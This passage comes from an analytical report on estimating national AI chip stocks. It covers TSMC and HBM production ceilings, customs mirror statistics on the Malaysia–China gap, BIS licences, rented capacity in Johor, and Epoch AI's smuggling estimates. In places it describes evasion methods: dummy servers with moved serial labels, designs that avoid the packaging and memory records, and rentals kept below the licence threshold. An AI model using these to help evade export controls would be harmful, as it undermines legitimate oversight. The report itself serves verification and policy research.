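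Chips in stock are a larger problem, since they have already used wafers and memory but do not yet appear in revenue. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products, $8.8 billion of unfinished products, and raw materials. Nvidia doesn't say how much of this is AI chips, so Epoch AI assumes they make up the same share of inventory as of revenue, 70–80%.

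Companies record inventory at production cost. An H200 costs Nvidia about $3,480 to make, by Epoch AI's estimate, and sells for $22,000–30,000. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, worth $2.4 billion at cost. Dividing that sum by the selling price would give only about 80,000–110,000 chips. Nvidia was left with another stockpile in April 2025, when the US restricted exports of the H20. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down that 600,000–700,000 H20s were unsold, which agrees with separately reported figures. The two stockpiles held at least 1.3 million chips that a sales-based count would have missed at the time.

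Unfinished chips are harder to account for, because some consist only of a logic die while others already have their memory attached. Epoch AI first assumed that half had reached packaging and now assumes 70%, because a chip spends most of its unfinished weeks in packaging, assembly and testing. Google and Amazon don't record unfinished chips on their own balance sheets, because outside partners manage production. Epoch AI projects the two companies' early 2026 output from the previous year's trend and Broadcom's guidance to investors, and its estimate probably understates how many components they use.

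### What the manufacturers know

TSMC knows how many wafers it starts for each customer, how many dies pass their tests and how many packages leave its factories, but outsiders see its revenue from each process generation. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing that revenue by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which makes 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, which suggests that the assumed price may be somewhat too low.

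TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes that capacity grew evenly between them. JP Morgan's estimate of the CoWoS wafers that Nvidia used in 2024 is only 3% above Epoch AI's. For 2025, however, JP Morgan estimates 96,000 wafers for Broadcom, while Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google's TPUs alone. JP Morgan may be including chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, but outsiders can't tell because its method isn't public. Agreement between analysts may also partly reflect shared contacts in the industry.

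SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they ship, to whom and at what price, but outsiders have to infer the total from partial figures. SK Hynix said HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for one quarter in 2025. Epoch AI divides such figures by each company's estimated market share to estimate the total market. If Micron had 20% of the market, the total was about $10 billion that quarter, and if it had 25%, about $8 billion. Samsung's output is mostly estimated as what remains after subtracting the other two companies' shares.

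An inspector with the manufacturers' records could replace nearly all of these assumptions with counts. The inspector could also check TSMC's packaging records against the memory makers' shipments, since every H100 must correspond to five memory stacks sold.

### When the bottleneck moves

Taking the smallest of the three ceilings still works when the bottleneck changes, but relying on one input may not. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, so an estimate that assumed full use of packaging capacity would have been almost exactly right. TSMC then expanded capacity, and by the last quarter the designers used 84% of it, so the same method would have counted 19% too many chips. By then their share of HBM had reached 97%, which made memory the better input to watch.

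In 2026 logic wafers became scarce too. CNAS reported in May that TSMC's 3 nm factories had been running at around 100% of capacity since late 2025, up from about 70% early that year. They sometimes exceed 100% because TSMC delays maintenance, so even a factory's rated capacity isn't a firm upper limit. SemiAnalysis described packaging as "tight but easing", although analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million because of limited CoWoS capacity. TSMC's chief executive said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix said that the memory shortage could last until 2030. Nvidia's new Rubin chips add to demand for 3 nm wafers. As AI chips use a larger share of those wafers, the logic ceiling gets closer to their actual output. If they used half of all 3 nm wafers, the ceiling would be twice the number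 actually made.

AI companies can outbid other buyers for production slots, so the number of AI chips could still rise quickly without new factories. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. Memory makers can likewise convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, although HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte. Past HBM output is therefore a weak guide to how much they could make a year later.

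Price changes also make the memory figures harder to use. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, according to CNAS, and HBM's share of the four designers' component spending grew from 52% to 63% in two years. If the price of HBM doubled and an estimator kept using the old price to convert sales into chips, the estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

An upper limit on the number of chips can be too low if it leaves out new suppliers. TSMC's first factory in Arizona now makes 4 nm chips, and the company plans five more there. Records from its Taiwanese plants alone would miss that output. Intel and Samsung offer packaging that can replace CoWoS for some designs, and none of these records cover Chinese chip and memory makers. Epoch AI allows for other logic manufacturers by assuming that TSMC has 85–95% of the world's capacity, but its packaging figure covers only TSMC.

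Some chip designs can avoid the packaging and memory bottlenecks. The American company Cerebras makes processors from whole wafers and keeps the memory on the silicon itself, so its chips need neither HBM nor CoWoS. Its WSE-2 uses TSMC's 7 nm process, so it also falls outside Epoch AI's count of 3–5 nm wafers. Such chips are a small part of the market today, but a state that wanted to hide production would have good reason to choose a design that does not appear in the packaging and memory figures.

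## Do shipment records show where the chips went?

Factory and sales records help estimate how many AI chips exist, but a chip packaged in Taiwan could end up in Virginia, Malaysia or Shanghai. Most chips cross at least one border, and the companies that ship them have to declare them to customs. A declaration lists a tariff code for the type of goods, along with their value, weight, country of origin and destination. Governments publish monthly totals by code and partner country, but most keep the individual declarations private.

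### What the tariff codes cover

Most countries share a system of six-digit tariff codes, none of which is for AI chips. A processor shipped on its own has the code 854231, whether it is meant for a data centre or a laptop. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses that code as a proxy for AI chips and 847180 as a proxy for servers, but the World Trade Atlas, a site that analyses trade data, points out that the codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. World imports under 854231 came to $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia earned about $100 billion outside China from its whole Hopper generation over roughly three years, so most of the trade under this code must be in other chips.

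A chip's customs code also changes as it moves through assembly. Once a factory mounts it on a board, it may count as a computer part, and inside a server it counts as a computer. This makes some countries' chip imports look far too small. The United States must import, on net, around 15% of the world's chip production to meet its needs, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI. The country reported only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total, because most of its foreign chips arrive inside finished products. Other chips are counted twice, because UN statistics list Hong Kong and mainland China separately. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong, for example, adds to world exports at each step.

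Countries can add digits to the trade codes for more detail, and US codes have ten. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to identify the US codes for goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025, but they include much besides chips. Tariffs can also distort the data, because an importer whose goods could fit two codes has a reason to choose the exempt one. Exemptions covered about 69% of AI-related imports, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

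Weight can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones, because AI servers are worth much more per kilogram. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg and sells for roughly $280,000, or $2,200 per kilogram. Suppose ordinary servers cost $400 per kilogram and a country imports 295 tonnes of servers for $200 million in one month. If the shipments contain only these two types, AI servers account for about half the value, or $100 million. But if ordinary servers cost $500 per kilogram, the AI servers' share falls to $68 million. Memory prices alone could cause that $100 difference per kilogram.

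### From trade values to national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November, is the source of the 72% American and 10% Chinese shares given earlier. It uses domestic production data as well as customs data because chips that Huawei makes and sells in China never cross a border. For other chips, it starts with Taiwan's exports, which cover most of the supply.

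A chip's first destination is often only an assembly site. Waugh found that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in AI-related products, and Mexican factories build many of the servers that Americans buy. Crediting each chip to the first country it reached after Taiwan would make Mexico seem to have a huge stock.

An estimator can correct for re-exports by subtracting each country's exports from its imports, but assembly adds value to the goods. Suppose Taiwan sends Mexico chips worth $1 billion, and Mexican factories build them into servers that sell for 38% more than the chips inside. Mexico then exports $1.38 billion of servers to the United States, and simple subtraction gives it a stock of minus $380 million. Dividing the exports by 1.38 removes the added value and gives the correct stock, zero. If the estimator assumed a 50% difference instead, $80 million of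 chips would appear to have stayed in Mexico. At 25%, Mexico would appear to have exported about $100 million more in chips than it received.

Customs codes don't reveal computing capacity, so estimators have to convert the remaining dollars into it. A billion dollars buys about 88,000 H20s (13,000 H100e) or about 23,000 GB300s (58,000 H100e). If the assumed prices are wrong by the same percentage everywhere, the error cancels out in national shares. An error in the assumed mix of chip models doesn't cancel out, and China's mix has differed most from everyone else's because Nvidia made special chips for it. Estimators who take the mix from sales data also bring in the errors of the sales method.

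### The gap between Malaysia's records and China's

Each international shipment should be recorded twice, as an export by one country and as an import by the other. Comparing the two records, a method known as mirror statistics, can reveal goods that one side did not declare. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied this method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

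Smuggling would produce this pattern if only one side had a reason to hide the trade. US export controls give a seller in Malaysia a reason to mislabel restricted servers, but they don't bind the Chinese buyer, who needs customs clearance to import them. The missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 90,000 chips if it was all spent on eight-chip H100 servers. Spent on Blackwell racks at about $42,000 per chip, it would have bought around 76,000 chips with the computing capacity of 190,000 H100s. Either amount is well below Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

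Juniewicz claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling, and there are innocent explanations:

- Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and exporters don't. Even if these added 10%, they would explain only about $0.35 billion.
- Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 would count as Chinese imports in January 2024. One average month of the recorded imports is about $0.16 billion.
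- Malaysia may have recorded some servers as exports to Singapore or Hong Kong, if that was where they went first, while China recorded Malaysia as their origin.
- The two customs services may have put the same goods under different codes, for example as computer parts in Malaysia and as servers in China.
- Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the export statistics at all.

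Differences in freight and timing are too small to explain much of the gap. Routing and classification could in principle account for all of it. The missing servers also need not contain restricted chips, because the trade codes cover ordinary servers too. One test is whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to include the missing servers. Another is whether trade between Malaysia and China shows a similar gap for goods that no one has a reason to smuggle. A gap that appeared only for servers and widened when controls tightened would be much stronger evidence of smuggling.

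Diversion on this scale would not show up in the total flow into Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year. The servers that went missing over two years are worth less than two months of trade at that rate. Buyers may also have been stocking up before a US rule, due in May 2025, that would have restricted chip sales to most countries. Malaysia's imports of graphics processors hit a record in April, and TrendForce reported that their final destination was unclear.

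Malaysia has since tried to improve its records. Its trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as reported by Fortune (2025). In July 2025 Malaysia introduced a licensing system for advanced chips of American origin, according to the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy research institute. Licences could supply the detail that tariff codes lack, but they would not record smuggled chips.

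Comparing export and import records would be much less useful if a state under an agreement wanted to hide its chips. The Malaysian gap is visible because China published import figures that it could have withheld or altered. Without them, outsiders would have only the exporters' records, which smugglers have the strongest reason to falsify.

### Individual shipments

Commercial databases include some countries' customs declarations, which sometimes name a chip model. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip H100 server. An earlier search by the investigative group All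 Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments worth $642,060. On one route it traced, A100s went from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan to a Vietnamese company, and the trail led to a company in Suzhou, China.

At $25,700 per chip, C4ADS's shipments would contain about 520 chips. The gap in the Malaysian server statistics is about 240 times the value of those shipments. The two figures cover different routes and periods, but if even a tenth of the gap was smuggling, the search through individual shipments missed nearly all of it. C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the available documents name. The search would miss shippers who write "computer parts" on the form or ship through a country whose declarations are private. Careless and small-scale shippers are therefore probably overrepresented among the cases found.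 The total is a minimum, and estimating the true volume from it would require knowing what share of shipments the search could detect.

C4ADS also looked at Chinese government records, which don't depend on the exporter's honesty. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. Unlike customs totals, these records confirm that chips reached named buyers. But they cover only institutions that publish their purchases, and private companies, which buy far more chips, don't have to.

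C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The import records show that the hardware reached Southeast Asia, but not who uses it now.

### Licences and deliveries

For legal sales, export licences list the chip model, quantity and buyer, which customs codes lack. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, normally keeps the licences confidential. In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released BIS tables covering December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The licences cover advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS approved Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance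 and Tencent, and AMD to sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | over 879,000 |
| Nvidia had made for Chinese orders by early March 2026 | about 250,000 |
| BIS tables of 11 May record as shipped | none |

The production figure comes from IFP, a Washington think tank, and covers new H200s only. Nvidia reportedly halted production in March to wait for import approvals from Beijing, then said it would restart. It has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. A shortage of chips probably didn't stop the shipments, since Nvidia already held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025.

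An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so counting every approved chip as a delivered H200 would add nearly 0.9 million H100e to China's stock. That is almost twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's legal purchases up to the spring of 2026. Licences are therefore best treated as an upper limit on one kind of import during the period they cover. The released tables don't show whether companies later shipped the chips under amended licences or through other countries.

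BIS also requires independent testing of the products in the United States before export. If the testers handled every chip rather than samples, their records would give a second count that is much closer to the number delivered.

### Capacity rented abroad

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, Chinese customs had nothing to record. Malaysian customs would have recorded the servers' arrival, perhaps years earlier, but not who would later rent them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such capacity because it covers only chips physically moved into China.

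Analysts estimate rented capacity by tracking data centres and their customers. The sites most likely to serve Chinese tenants are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, these sites added about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Analysts often have to infer who the tenant is. For example, DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, earns 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, TikTok's original owner.

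In April ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's computing capacity. Its new model puts the share at about a fifth in November, although estimated rented capacity rose from about 0.9 million H100e (a third of the spring total of 2.8 million) to roughly 1.2 million. The new figures imply a total of around 6 million H100e, more than double the spring estimate, partly because the stock grew and partly because the model changed.

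That leaves about 4.8 million H100e inside China. Epoch AI's figure of 10% of the world total would give only 2.4 million if that total was about 24 million in mid-2026, and growth since then would close only part of the gap. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. The two sources evidently disagree about chips on Chinese territory as well as rented ones, so uncertainty over renting explains only part of the wide range.

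### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS issued a rule that would create records of rented capacity. According to ChinaTalk, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule covers companies with Chinese parents, and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. Data centres must answer questions about their customers, and BIS will treat those that refuse as potential violators. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences.

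The rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chip shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments each month. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, June 2025) had proposed a notification requirement for AI chips because data on smuggling were so hard to collect.

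With these records, BIS could list the chips sent legally to each of the five countries by model and buyer, without relying on tariff codes. It could compare that list with the capacity that data centre operators report, and if the reported capacity were too low to account for the chips, that would be a reason to look for diversion. It could also use the answers about customers to add up the capacity that Chinese companies rent. But licence files are normally confidential, so outside estimators would gain little unless BIS published totals or Congress released them again.

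The rule would still miss some capacity. A hundred data centres could each rent the equivalent of 700 H100s to Chinese customers, 70,000 in total, without any of them reaching the threshold. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also relies on intermediaries to answer truthfully and on the Commerce Department to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will.

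Capacity that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks videos for users, needs no licence. ByteDance could plausibly claim that exemption for some of its servers, and BIS alone decides how to interpret and check the claim. If BIS readily accepted such claims, much of the capacity in Johor could be missing from the licence records.

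## How many chips have been smuggled?

Smugglers don't apply for licences and they falsify customs forms, so estimators start with the cases that investigators and journalists have found, then guess how many they missed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval runs from well below to more than three times ChinaTalk's figure of 463,000 H100e for all of China's legal purchases of foreign chips.

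Someone outside China diverts a smuggled chip from its declared buyer or destination, and someone then sells it to the Chinese company that will use it. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips separately at each of these two stages. The estimates should roughly agree because every smuggled chip passes through both.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI lists a dozen diversion cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for about 252,000 H100e, or 89% of the total. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other involves chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose imports C4ADS examined. The list leaves out known failed attempts, such as the ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200s that law enforcement stopped, according to Fortune (2026).

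Orders can include many more chips than arrive. The Wire China reports from an American defendant's plea agreement that he at first agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s through Hao Global. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 believed to have reached China. In a Taiwanese case that came after Epoch AI's list, prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of them reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. At eight chips per server, that is about 590 chips, or 1,500 H100e.

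Some of the smaller entries now have better evidence. Epoch AI estimated about 10,000 chips for the Singaporean cloud company Aperia. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has since charged a businessman over 917 servers that two other companies bought from Aperia. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

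### Supermicro: $2.5 billion or $510 million

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Steven Chang, and a contractor, Willy Sun. The indictment contains two amounts, which The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* distinguishes. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of servers allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give only one amount. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* describes a conspiracy to divert $2.5 billion of technology, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* describes the diversion of $510 million.

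Using $2.5 billion rather than $510 million changes the count by a factor of five. Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s, so $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At the same prices, $510 million bought about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer had nowhere to use so many servers and that most of them went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. The servers' power needs give the allegation some support. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, and Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

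Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers before a Commerce Department inspection. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies, so an inspector might have found nothing missing.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

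### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal if the chips stay outside China. Since it started in 2023 with no chips, its books should balance easily:

*chips imported (at least 136,000) − chips found (about 86,000) = at least 50,000 missing*

The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data up to November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia produced the other figure when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Comparing what records imply with what inspectors find is called a mass balance. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips equal 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), assuming that 80% of them were B200s.

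The gap between the customs count and the audit doesn't show where the missing chips went. The customs count could be too high, Megaspeed could have sold some chips legally, or the auditors could have missed a warehouse. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Epoch AI therefore assumes that between zero and 50,000 of the chips reached China.

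Nvidia's account also has problems. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, Grunewald reports. Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found rows of racks without their GPUs, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in finding the chips and an unusually close relationship with Megaspeed. Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive, and was back as chief executive by early December.

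Megaspeed has also received more chips since the audit. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached its Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal block list, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. At about $42,000 per Blackwell chip, that is roughly 19,000 chips. The 136,000 figure can include only those that arrived by November, so a new inventory would have to account for a higher total. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct an inventory but has not disclosed how many chips it owns.

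Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice and Commerce departments have confirmed a criminal investigation and promised to prosecute any crimes that "may have occurred", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Singapore investigated Megaspeed for false declarations about server purchases and dropped the case for lack of evidence (ETV Bharat, 2026). Malaysia is still examining whether the subsidiary re-exported any chips, and its prime minister says there is no evidence that it did.

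Nvidia's general position has shifted. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips, and argued that a Blackwell system weighing nearly two tons was too heavy to smuggle in volume. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Huang riferisce lo stop a Megaspeed*. He also said Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed because it refused to let inspectors open some boxes. Nvidia imposed the block in June 2025, so the refusal must have come before the late-2025 audit and does not by itself contradict the claim to have counted everything.

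### From detected cases to a total

To turn the list of cases into a total, Epoch AI reduces it for allegations that may be false or overstated, and then increases it for smuggling that nobody detected:

*total smuggled = alleged H100e × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate*

A simplified calculation with middle values counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips (106,000 H100e), half of the missing Megaspeed chips (55,000) and all of the smaller cases (30,000), for a total of 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also discounts for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 612,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own median from the diversion side is about 530,000. The two figures can differ because Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value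 for each uncertain input.

Changing one input at a time in the simplified version gives these totals:

| Input | Value for a low total | Total (H100e) | Value for a high total | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 191,000 | 10% | 1,530,000 |
| Accuracy of reporting | 61% | 467,000 | 94% | 719,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China | $510 million | 366,000 | $2.5 billion | 725,000 |
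| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China | none | 434,000 | 50,000 | 790,000 |

The detection rate changes the total eightfold, while no other input changes it by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's interval for the diversion estimate, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is about as wide as uncertainty in the detection rate alone would make it. The error is also lopsided because the formula divides by the rate. The total falls by 175,000 if the true rate is 35% instead of 25%, but rises by 408,000 if it is 15%.

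Epoch AI bases this detection rate partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than drug smuggling, because a repeat offender who is caught leaves records of earlier sales, while a seized drug shipment reveals little about earlier ones. This is a reasonable argument for a rate above 10%, but it gives no basis for choosing between 20% and 50%. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the simplified total would be 255,000.

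New cases are hard to interpret. In October 2026, according to Diario TI, the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer for allegedly exporting more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. If the servers were all eight-chip H100 machines at $280,000 each, they held about 8,600 chips, or 5% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024. The case is not on Epoch AI's list, so the list was incomplete, but filling the gap would take dozens of cases like it.

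Two people who know the Megaspeed executive Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) told The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If these were H100s and H200s, adding them to the list and still dividing by 25% would more than double the total, to about 1.4 million H100e. But the detection rate should rise too, because a larger share of smuggling would have come to light. The chips may also overlap with the ones already missing from Megaspeed, and the claim rests on two unnamed people.

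Recent smuggling has also had less time to become public. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the public indictment, and other investigations may still be secret. Applying a single detection rate to 2024 and 2025 will therefore tend to understate smuggling in 2025.

Researchers could measure the smuggling rate directly by checking whether a random sample of chips sold in Southeast Asia is still there. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers confirm where their chips are and covers more than 100,000 chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it voluntarily. Nvidia plans to make it compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips.

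The detection rate would probably be lower if a government smuggled chips for a secret stock, because it could use its own shell companies and customs officials and would not need to advertise. At a rate of 5%, the same 153,000 H100e would imply a total of about 3 million.

### Vendors and volumes

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, and then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers:

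*chips smuggled = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share sold through dealers*

One estimate for 2024 assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, which multiply to about 117,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors, so the total would be about 143,000. Before adding chips that don't go through vendors, the lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million.

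The width of the range also depends on how the simulation draws the vendors' volumes. Giving every vendor the same volume in each draw makes the range too wide, because one extreme value applies to the whole market, while varying the vendors independently makes it too narrow, because their differences average out. Epoch AI combines variation that all vendors share with variation specific to each vendor, but it has no sales data to determine the right mixture.

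For 2025, when fewer reports counted vendors, Epoch AI widens its estimate of the number of vendors to between 20 and 200. It also allows for very large dealers between April and July, when the United States had banned the H20. The Financial Times found that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. At the roughly $42,000 per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply, the company sold about 9,600 chips in three months, or 38,000 a year.

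The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates' intervals overlap, but each covers about a tenfold range, so they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong. Epoch AI combines the estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on the diversion estimate because its cases include specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, which is higher than the simple average of the two medians (615,000) because both distributions have a few very large values that pull the median up when the draws are averaged.

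Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one side is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million instead of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two sides probably share some errors. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and Supermicro servers were among those the Financial Times found on sale in China. Journalists who miss a smuggling network will also tend to miss both its suppliers and its customers.

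### How independent are the estimates?

In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist made the estimate that the others build on. They modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, real cloud companies buy large numbers directly from manufacturers and send on a portion. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Server listings claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips, and card listings about 400. These listings imply a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

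The table gives the medians and 90% intervals as Epoch AI compiled them, except that the 2024 entries for ChinaTalk are the CNAS figure it adopted:

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 140,000 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
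| H100e, 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| H100e, both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates share sources, so they agree more closely than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. It also counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were weaker. This adds 37,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total. Epoch AI took the 2024 vendor count and the usual range of sales per vendor from CNAS. Its list also includes the $120 million and $103 million orders that Grunewald and Fist cite. Epoch AI mostly adds the evidence from Supermicro and Megaspeed and the Financial Times' report on the H20 ban.

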